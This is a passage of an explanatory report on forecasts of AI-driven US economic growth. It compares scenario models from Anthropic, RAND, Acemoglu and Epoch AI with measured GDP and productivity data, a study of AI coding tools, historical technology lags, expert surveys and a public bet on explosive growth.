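The results also depend on how fast investors supply capital, because someone has to pay for the computers that do the automated work. The paper assumes that capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what it earns. It describes this as a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, and justifies it on the grounds that companies can raise money worldwide for data centers and build them in a year or two. If capital grew by only 1 percent instead of 3, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without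 AI, not 32 percent.

### Why automated research adds so little

Automated research contributes almost nothing to growth in these scenarios. They assume that the country spends the same share of GDP on research with or without AI, so if AI makes GDP 32 percent larger, the research budget is 32 percent larger too. In the extreme scenario, this raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, which leaves the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Even if the country kept up the extra research for decades, the stock would end up only about 10 percent larger, because good ideas get harder to find.

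This effect is small partly because better research doesn't improve AI in the model. The model takes AI's abilities and cost savings as inputs chosen in advance, so they already include any gains from AI systems improving themselves. The paper describes the research effect as a likely lower bound. In Davidson and colleagues' model of explosive growth, which Korinek also worked on, discoveries do lead to more automation. The Anthropic result is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion because the model behind it could not have produced one.

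### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out weak demand, although unemployment in the extreme scenario reaches 12 percent overall and 18 percent among office and professional workers. The unemployed would spend less, so GDP would probably be lower than in the model. But the model also leaves out the demand from building data centers, which would raise GDP in the first years.

They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which would raise growth by letting AI take over physical work too. This omission is the main reason they stop at 2030. Government policy could raise or lower growth. Rules that reserve tasks for licensed professionals would slow adoption, while payments to the unemployed would keep up spending and faster building permits would help investors. A financial crash or a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic would lower GDP, possibly by more than AI had added.

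A less obvious omission is the link between the economy's growth rate and the return savers require. According to the paper, adding this link to the model could raise the return on capital substantially. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so capital would be scarcer and growth slower.

In the extreme scenario, the omitted factors that would reduce growth probably matter more until 2030 than those that would increase it. Mass unemployment and intense competition for capital would begin immediately, while robots could contribute much only after factories had built them in large numbers. Over a longer period, robotics and research could easily outweigh the other omitted factors.

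### The 44 trillion dollar figure

On October 17, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok that US GDP could reach 44 trillion dollars by 2030, up from a little over 30 trillion now. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026), one of the company's internal models was "forecasting" this. Clark admitted that the number "sounds very outlandish" and said it followed from the technology continuing to improve.

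The number comes from the extreme scenario. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public web page about the model, lists GDP in 2030 as 34.1 trillion dollars in the modest scenario, 36.3 trillion in the substantial one and 44.4 trillion in the extreme one, all in 2025 prices. Since 44.4 trillion is 32.4 percent above the path without AI, that path would reach about 33.5 trillion. The economy would therefore gain roughly 3 trillion dollars without AI, and AI would add another 11 trillion in the extreme scenario.

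Clark's figure depends on the extreme inputs, which the web page says would likely require AI that improves itself and businesses that adopt it quickly. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any scenario and say the scenarios are not predictions. Some of their reviewers thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment. News coverage left out much of this. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) reported a forecast that output could "nearly double", although a rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47 percent. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) was more accurate and specified "singularity-like conditions".

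In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of 10 percent a year. This is close to what people mean by 10 percent growth, with slow growth at first and more than 15 percent at the end. If a rival of the same size followed the same path eight months later, the leader's economy would be roughly a tenth larger than the rival's at the start of 2030.

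### Tools and agents over twenty years

RAND, an American research organization, has looked further ahead. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people with their work. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers entirely, and firms can get more of them by buying computers. Output in Agent World is

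*Y* = *K*^*a* × [*A* × (*L* + *w* × *N*)]^(1 − *a*)

This is the production function from the previous section with AI agents added. *N* is the number of agents, and each does the work of *w* people. The exponent *a* is 0.35. Agents and people are perfect substitutes, so no human task can become a bottleneck.

Nobody knows how many agents a given amount of computing power can support, or how good they will be. Sytsma therefore ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges. Across the runs, one agent does the work of one to ten people, the country spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on computing hardware each year, and the number of agents per unit of hardware varies by a factor of a thousand.

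Tool World grows by an average of 2.0 percent a year, slightly more than the 1.8 percent without AI. Agent World grows by an average of 5.8 percent, 3.8 percentage points faster than Tool World. The median difference is only 2.6 points, because a few runs with enormous growth pull up the average. Those runs also inflate the average gap in GDP. Agent World's GDP in 2045 is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but an economy growing at Agent World's median rate of 4.6 percent would be only 1.7 times as large as Tool World after 20 years.

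A model without bottlenecks produces slower growth than Anthropic's extreme scenario because Sytsma makes the economy buy its AI workforce. When agents need a lot of hardware and investment is low, they remain few for many years. The number of agents per unit of hardware and the share of GDP spent on hardware best predicted Agent World's advantage over Tool World. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grew slightly more slowly. Anthropic's scenario instead fixes the amount of work AI does by 2030 and has capital adjust to it, so it assumes a result that most of RAND's runs fail to reach.

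Research matters much more here than in Anthropic's model, but only late in the period and when AI agents do it on a large scale. Growth barely improves in economies where agents make up less than a quarter of all researchers, but the growth advantage becomes very large by 2045 where they make up 90 percent or more. Sytsma gives this advantage as more than 15, more than 25 and more than 30 percentage points in different places, so the exact figure is unreliable. Even in these economies, technological progress slows in the late 2030s as ideas get harder to find, then recovers after 2042, when the number of agents has grown enough to compensate.

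In most runs, Agent World begins to pull away only after 10 to 15 years, which is too late to benefit anyone during a short lead. A rival eight months behind would have its own agents long before then. Sytsma also estimates that getting self-replicating agents one year earlier would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP, with a range from 20 to 380 percent. That value comes from higher output through 2045 and would exist even without a rival, so it does not measure the benefit of being ahead of one.

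All these results assume that AI is safe, that people who lose their jobs find something else to do, and that the electricity and chips are available. Sytsma therefore intends Agent World as an upper bound, though a breakthrough outside his ranges could still exceed it.

### Models that pass 10 percent more easily

Korinek's earlier paper with Donghyun Suh, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), reaches growth of about 18 percent a year when AGI takes over all human work. The model treats AGI as capital that can perfectly replace labor, as Sytsma explains, so the result resembles the fully automated economy in the previous section. With 6 percent depreciation, 18 percent growth would need, for example, an investment share of 40 percent and 60 cents of output a year from each dollar of capital. Such growth is quite plausible once machines can do everything, but the model assumes that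 such machines arrive.

Epoch AI's GATE model, by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2025), tries to derive the arrival of automation from investment. Spending on chips and research yields more computing power, which allows AI to do more tasks. This raises GDP and the return on further spending. Potlogea and Ho find that growth in GATE exceeds 20 percent when 30 percent of tasks are automated. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI also does 30 percent of all work, and growth is 15 percent. The two models therefore differ mostly in when AI reaches that share. In GATE the date depends on computing power, so slow adoption by lawyers and hospital administrators affects it much less.

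### The low estimates in the same formula

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the standard source for the view that AI will do little for growth. He estimated that AI could affect about 20 percent of work and that using it would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of that, so AI would do 4.6 percent of all work. He also estimated that AI would cut labor costs by 27 percent where it is used. With his labor share of 0.57, TFP rises by 0.57 × 0.046 × 0.27, or about 0.7 percent over the decade. Sytsma cites Acemoglu's GDP estimate as 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of extra growth a year.

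These inputs are almost the same as those of Anthropic's modest scenario, in which AI can do 20 percent of all work, people use it for a fifth of that, costs fall by 26 percent, and TFP also rises by 0.7 percent. The main difference is that the modest scenario reaches this gain by 2030 rather than over ten years. With the extreme scenario's numbers, the same formula gives 0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 14 percent, so skeptics and optimists can reach very different results from the same theory.

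The cost saving can explain only part of the gap. *Not All Is Well with AI* (Acemoglu 2026), a talk at the World Bank, cited a trial in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56 percent faster, but called the overall results mixed. Even if AI cut costs by 56 percent in every task where people used it, Acemoglu's other inputs would yield a TFP gain of only 1.5 percent over the decade. The share of work done with AI matters more, because it is 4.6 percent in his estimate and 30 percent in the extreme scenario.

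That share depends as much on adoption as on ability. In the extreme scenario, AI could do half of all work by 2030 and cut costs by 55 percent. If people used it for only 20 percent of the work it could do, TFP would rise by about 5 percent instead of 14. A country could therefore have extremely capable AI and still grow by much less than 10 percent.

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, with a median of 0.68. Their lowest figure matches Acemoglu's, but their median is almost ten times as high. Reaching that median with Acemoglu's cost saving and labor share would require AI to do about 44 percent of all work after ten years. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with the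 spread of electricity and computers, and got a similar 0.8 to 1.3 points. These estimates are not pessimistic, and Korinek and colleagues place them near the substantial scenario. But adding even 1.3 points to growth of 2 percent gives 3.3 percent, far below 10.

AI use is still low enough to fit Acemoglu's estimate. The Anthropic paper puts AI's share of all work at 1.4 percent in mid-2026, while Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6 percent after ten years. Going from the modest scenario to 10 percent growth requires both that AI improve greatly and that businesses hand it about a tenth of the country's work within a single year.

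**What the models assume and how fast the economy grows**

| Model | Horizon | Highest growth per year | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | About 2.2 percent | AI does less than 5 percent of all work |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | About 3 percent | AI spreads about as productively as electricity or computers did |
| Anthropic, substantial scenario | 2030 | 5.4 percent | AI does 12 percent of all work by 2030 |
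| Anthropic, extreme scenario | 2030 | 15.4 percent | AI does 30 percent of all work by 2030, and capital arrives quickly |
| RAND, Tool World | 2045 | 2.0 percent on average | AI never replaces workers |
| RAND, Agent World | 2045 | 5.8 percent on average, above 10 percent in the fastest runs | Agents need little hardware, and the country buys a great deal of it |
| Korinek and Suh | After AGI arrives | About 18 percent | Machines can do all human work |
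| GATE | When AI does 30 percent of tasks | Above 20 percent | More computing power leads directly to more automation |

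## Measured evidence: how fast AI capability becomes output

The models disagree mainly about how much work AI will take over and how soon. Four years after ChatGPT came out, there are some American data to compare them with. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reviewed most of these data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that investment in data centers had climbed sharply. Consumers and firms were also using AI much more than before, though most firms still used it lightly or not at all. The effect on productivity in the whole economy appeared small when they did most of this work, in June 2026, but they think large and lasting effects are likely to come.

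### Growth from building AI

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy grew about 1.1 percent during the quarter itself, which would compound to 4.3 percent over a year. The bureau had first reported an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the upward revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

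But growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists growth of 4.4 percent for the third quarter of 2025, and the economy then almost stopped growing for three months. Over the four quarters to September 2026, growth was about 2.3 percent, an ordinary rate. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the current quarter.

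AI can raise GDP when people build it and when people use it. A new data center counts as output once it is built, even if its computers never do anything useful. But construction spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If a country spends 3 percent of its GDP on data centers every year, that spending contributes almost nothing beyond the economy's ordinary growth. To add a percentage point of growth each year, it would have to rise to about 4 percent of GDP, then 5, then 6. Forecasts of sustained 10 percent growth therefore depend on what people produce by using AI.

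The building boom is large. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports from BEA's first estimate that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, and in software at 9.6 percent. Niu (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%*, a Chinese news report on the revised figures, says total business investment grew at a rate of 16.1 percent. Business investment makes up about 14 percent of American GDP, so it accounts for a little over 2 percentage points of the quarter's growth before subtracting imports. That includes plenty of spending unrelated to AI.

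Imports matter because GDP counts only what a country produces at home. BEA adds up what consumers, firms and governments buy, adds exports, and subtracts imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. The subtraction removes foreign production that the spending total had included, so the servers neither raise nor lower GDP.

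Niu reports that imports took about 2.6 points off growth in the third quarter, and notes that many of the processors and memory chips for data centers come from Asia. Investment would have been lower without those imports, so adding the 2.6 points back does not show that the economy would have grown by 6.9 percent. Counting the full price of imported chips toward American growth would also be wrong.

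Building AI also uses resources that other industries want. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, which Rainey attributes to data centers crowding out home building. Carollo and colleagues found that shortages of data-center inputs such as memory chips, together with higher software prices, had noticeably raised headline inflation.

### Growth from using it

Gains from using AI should appear in labor productivity, or output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that U.S. labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the highest since 2020, and by 2.4 percent over the full year. Since the end of 2019, it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects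 causes that predate generative AI.

Two other BLS figures are more consistent with automation. Workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter, the lowest labor share since the series began in 1947, and productivity in nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent over the year. But the labor share has been drifting down since about 2000, long before companies had AI that could do office work, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

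We should expect a small effect at this stage. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet at the same stage. But counting users exaggerates AI's economic role, because somebody who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as somebody who uses it all day. Anthropic's paper put AI's share of all work at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. If AI cuts costs by 26 percent where people use it, the formula from the previous section gives a total gain to date of 0.6 × 0.014 × 0.30, or about a quarter of one percent. BEA's revision of a single quarter changed its estimate of GDP by almost as much.

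The statistics also have no entry for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels 2026) therefore estimates its effect indirectly, from differences between industries. The paper's main model suggests that AI raises productivity and reduces the use of inputs, but the result isn't fully robust. National data can rule out that AI is already adding several percentage points a year to productivity growth, but they don't yet show whether the effect will stay small or is the early part of a large one.

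### Where the gain went in programming

Studies of individual tasks find much bigger effects, typically gains of 15 to 50 percent. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that such gains do not automatically show up in the productivity of firms, let alone of the economy. Programming is the best place to see why, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at every stage.

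Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been equally active exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. Developers might adopt new tools just before busy periods, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on two tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.

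The AI tools came in three generations. The first was autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. Next came agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, and then agents that carry out a whole assignment alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

**Software output after adopting AI tools**

| Stage of the work | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
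| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Some of the drop near the top of the table probably means little, since AI may write longer code. The drop after pull requests is more informative, because at that point people have to read the changes, decide whether they belong in the product, and prepare a version for users. AI produced far more code for them to review without giving them more time to review it.

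Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. To see how tight that is, suppose finished software depends equally on code, *X*, and human review, *Z*, and both start at 1:

*Y* = [½ × *X*^(−3) + ½ × *Z*^(−3)]^(−1/3)

If the amount of review stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24 percent, and an unlimited supply raises it by 26 percent. Most of the gain comes from the first doubling. After that, better code-writing adds at most 5 percentage points unless review speeds up too. The paper's own model has several layers, but the logic is the same.

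More of the gain disappeared after release. The researchers tracked new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025, but their total use in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The data can't show whether many of the extra applications are poor or users need longer to find the good ones.

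The 180 percent figure also overstates the rise in total code, because it averages each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but the two together produce only 11 percent more. In the sample, too, the least active developers gained most in percentage terms. The agents that work alongside a developer raised commits by 217 percent in the least active quarter and by 62 percent in the most active.

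Other features of the study make it too pessimistic about the long run. It leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the value. The data end in December 2025, and later models can do more of the reviewing. The study also follows developers for only 30 weeks after they adopt a tool, which is hardly long enough for a company to move its programmers from writing code to checking it. Over several years, firms can reorganize around a bottleneck, so the elasticity should be higher.

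But the short-run number may be the right one for a country with a short lead, since eight months is about 35 weeks. If the elasticity between tasks across the economy were also 0.25, making half of all tasks free could raise output at most 2.5-fold, compared with fourfold at the 0.5 in Anthropic's scenarios. The comparison is loose, because shoppers can switch between products more easily than a software company can skip testing. Still, most of the economy has more steps that need people than programming does, and many of those steps are physical.

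### How long earlier technologies took

Slow reorganization also explains why earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity growth.

**Time from first use to a clear rise in productivity growth**

| Technology | Starting point | Clear rise | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years |
| Electricity, in the United States | Edison's New York power station, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
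| Computers, in the United States | First commercial models, 1951 | About 1995 | About 45 years |
| Computers, counted from the microprocessor | 1971 | About 1995 | About 25 years |

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth in the first decades of the nineteenth century, and about 0.4 points at its peak between 1850 and 1870. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most industries. Electricity's gains were delayed largely because factories had to be redesigned. Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Many owners who switched replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and laid out the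 factory to suit the flow of work, which often meant building a new factory.

If AI took as long as computers did after the microprocessor, its effect would become visible in the late 2040s, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. There is good reason to expect it sooner, because AI reaches users as software, over the internet and on devices they already have. When a company improves the model behind its tool, every customer can have the better version the same day, whereas a factory owner in 1900 had to install a new motor to get a better one. In the programming study, the gain in commits among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5.

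AI can also do some of the work of its own adoption. A capable coding agent could do much of the software rewriting that Amodei gave as one cause of slow uptake, and could prepare the documents that a company's lawyers want to see. People would still have to decide whether to trust it, and a good deal of waiting would remain, including required notice periods that smarter software can't shorten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

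A lag of five or ten years between AI capability and economic output would be very short by historical standards, but still many times longer than the current American lead in AI.

### How fast factories could multiply

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought expect fast growth to reach the physical economy too. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once the two are of similar size, overall research effort would grow far faster than it does now. They think this would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and then probably an explosive expansion of industry. They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where researchers have to wait for experiments.

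Their colleagues Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson described the industrial part in a 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*. At first, AI would direct human workers, telling each what to do next and catching mistakes. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would make the parts for more robots and factories. Hadshar and Davidson estimate that such a system could reproduce itself about once a year with today's physical technology. Much later, they think, microscopic machines could do so in days or weeks.

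Under the formula *sA* − *d*, an industry that reinvests everything it makes and loses 6 percent of its capital to wear each year must produce 1.06 dollars of output a year per dollar of capital to double annually. That is about twice the 0.5 used earlier for a whole economy. Such a yield is not absurd, because a country's capital includes houses and roads that produce little an industry could reinvest, and because robots can work in factories that now stand idle at night.

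But the formula assumes that this year's output is in use by next year. If new factories start two years later than that, the same industry grows by about 45 percent a year instead of 100. With a delay of three years, it grows by about 36 percent. Construction times therefore slow growth considerably and matter most at the beginning, but these rates are still extraordinary, so the delays don't refute the idea of an industrial explosion.

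Data centers are the quickest of the necessary buildings to build. They usually take a year or two, but in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had 100,000 AI chips running in Memphis after 122 days. It saved time by using an empty factory and bringing in its own gas turbines. Chip plants take longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

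Power supply can be slower still. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from the request for a grid connection to operation. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia each took more than ten years to build. Developers can put gas turbines next to the data center to get power sooner, but the manufacturers have long waiting lists and need time to expand their factories.

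Some of these delays come from permits and labor shortages, which a determined government or a large supply of robots could reduce. xAI's Memphis site shows how much time a determined builder can save. But xAI bought its chips from an existing supply chain and housed them in an existing building, and an industry that doubles every year soon outgrows both.

It also has to start small. Suppose the output of robots that can build more robots and factories starts at 0.1 percent of GDP and doubles every year. The robots would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 6.4 in the seventh. They wouldn't lift a country from 2 percent growth to more than 10 percent until the eighth year, or the fourth if output doubled every six months. A leader eight months ahead would be at an early stage of either process when its rival got the same technology, and a chip plant started on the first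 day of that lead would still be under construction.

### What GDP misses

GDP records what people pay for, so it can understate what AI gives them. If someone gets equally good tax advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300, measured GDP may fall by $300, although the person is $300 better off. Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. A $20 monthly subscription can buy access to a far more capable model than it did a year earlier, and statisticians have to estimate how much of the improvement to count as extra output.

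Companies that reorganize around AI spend staff time on new procedures and training, which the accounts mostly treat as an ordinary cost instead of an investment. Measured productivity can therefore be too low during the changeover and too high afterward. BEA's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*, a summary of the work by Highfill and Samuels, says economic statistics may need a "paradigm shift" to capture such technologies. Better measurement would probably raise the current figures somewhat, but the programming study suggests it wouldn't reveal a boom, because finished releases also rose much less than the amount of code.

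GDP can also overstate the gains because it doesn't subtract the wear on machines. A country that replaces its AI chips every few years has to spend a lot just to keep the computing power it has, and the domestic part of that spending counts toward GDP.

These gaps matter more when a government compares itself with a rival. The accounts value most government output at what it cost to produce. If an intelligence agency used AI to find a way into another country's military networks, GDP would include the agency's salaries and computing bills, whatever the access was worth. Imported chips add little to GDP when they arrive, but the country can use them immediately. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or roughly a quarter of one percent of American GDP from 1942 to 1945.

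An AI that is very good at breaking into computers could therefore change the balance of power between two countries before it had any visible effect on growth. It needs no new factories or customers, and it can skip most of the reviews that delay commercial software, although somebody still has to authorize an attack. The same is true of AI that breaks codes or analyzes satellite pictures. Ships, missiles and large numbers of drones would take longer, because even if AI designed them quickly, factories would still have to build them, and those factories face much the same delays as the rest of the physical economy.

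## Surveys, bets and interest rates: what people expect

The data so far fit either a small effect or the start of a large one, so anyone planning for the next decade has to rely partly on forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public what they expected of the American economy in 2030 and 2050 (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The AI experts came from AI companies, research institutions and think tanks, and the superforecasters had an exceptional record of predicting world events.

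The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 percent a year, which is far below 10 percent but a little above the 1.7 to 2 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically project.

The respondents expected AI to keep improving. They divided their probability among three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work and does years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid one 14 percent.

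Even assuming the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, and experts overall expected about 4 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, calculates in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), that 3.5 percent growth would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than 2.5 percent growth would. At 10 percent growth, the economy would gain that lead in a little over three years. The economists were unsure, and their 80 percent range for the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent.

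Their written reasons included work that still needs people, the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, an aging population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants. Several noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles.

Slow adoption seems a weak explanation for 3.5 percent growth in the rapid scenario, because by 2050 firms would have had 20 years to adopt machines as cheap and reliable as people. Low saving would explain it better, since in the earlier arithmetic an economy that had automated all work but invested only 20 percent of its output grew at 4 percent.

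### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they did nine months earlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey of the panel from June and July 2026. The median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gives a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. This survey had different respondents from the earlier one and covered all advanced economies, so the rise from 3.5 to 5 percent doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

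The economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. If growth of 10 percent then has a one-in-ten chance, the chance of both is 1.4 percent. The total chance of such growth should be somewhat higher, because it could also follow slower progress that speeds up after 2030. But answers to a question about 2050 wouldn't reflect a burst of growth that starts in 2032 and ends by 2045, which is the kind that would matter most to a country with a short lead.

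The panel's forecasts for poorer countries also bear on the rivalry. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert expects emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6 percent in 2050, up from 4.4 percent in 2025. Growth in advanced economies would rise more, from 2 to 5 percent, but would still be slower. International statistics usually put China in the emerging group, but the forecast is a poor guide to China itself because the group also includes many countries far from the frontier of AI.

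In October 2026, EconoTimes reported that about 80 percent of each group in a survey by the institute expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. The question wasn't about GDP, however, and the world might not look very different after a single year of 10 percent growth.

Growth forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about growth directly, the median answer was 2.5 percent. The median was 5.3 percent in the survey by Korinek and colleagues, which used a model to derive growth from people's predictions about AI. Either the model overestimates how much AI progress raises growth, or people haven't worked out what their expectations of AI imply for the economy.

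### Economists and AI insiders

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), compares many of the published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth in the decade to 2035. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts 0.15 percentage points. An International Monetary Fund paper forecasts 0.2 points for Europe, and the bank Goldman Sachs forecasts 1.5. Korinek and Suh's model and Epoch AI's GATE give much higher figures, of 18 and 30 points.

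Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the pattern in Cunningham's chart, where almost all economists expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to growth, while AI insiders expect much more. The predictions of 10 to 30 percent or more by Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas are typical of the insiders.

The entries in this list disagree less than they appear to, because some measure total factor productivity, others labor productivity or GDP, and they cover different parts of the world. A model's result may also differ from what its author believes. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not predict that U.S. growth will average 30 percent over the next ten years. He expects such growth to take longer and points out that the model may be wrong.

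Each side has an explanation for the other's numbers. Moll and Imas think insiders may be extrapolating from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. They also suspect some motivated reasoning and some infatuation with the elegant mathematics of growth theory. Insiders usually say that economists underestimate how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues credit Cunningham with the clearest version of this view, that the two camps disagree mainly about the pace of AI progress.

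The survey suggests that disagreement about AI's capabilities explains little of the disagreement in forecasts. Economists put the combined chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent, and AI experts put it at 62 percent. According to the researchers' own summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), disagreement about capabilities accounted for only 5.2 percent of the variance in forecasts. For example, suppose two people agree that growth will be 3.5 percent with rapid progress and 2.5 percent otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 40 percent, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.3 points. Two people who expect 2 and 8 percent growth from the same AI differ by 6 points.

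But the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Respondents who agree about 2030 may still disagree about how much better AI will be in 2040, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about economic effects. So the 5.2 percent probably understates how much of the disagreement is about AI's abilities.

The AI experts' median forecast was also 2.5 percent, and forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups. The best-known predictions of double-digit growth therefore don't represent what people who work on AI generally expect. Company leaders and essayists with dramatic forecasts have more reason to publish them than an engineer who expects 2.5 percent.

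### The bet on 15 percent

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet Moll agreed to in August 2026 on whether US GDP per person, after inflation, will rise by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 that it will. Moll and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 that it won't, including $40,000 from Moll.

The rise is measured from the highest level reached at least a year earlier. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 85 in a recession and then recovers to 98. That is growth of 15 percent from the bottom, but MacAskill's side wins only if GDP per person reaches 115. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

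Each dollar on the fast-growth side wins four if growth reaches the threshold. If *p* is the probability that it does, the expected profit on that dollar is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

This is positive when *p* is above 20 percent. The odds therefore suggest that MacAskill thinks the chance is above 20 percent and Moll thinks it is below, but they don't show how far above or below. Someone betting on fast growth would collect when the country was already much richer and an extra $100,000 meant less, so they may want a probability well above 20 percent before betting. This matters less for MacAskill, because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or related risks.

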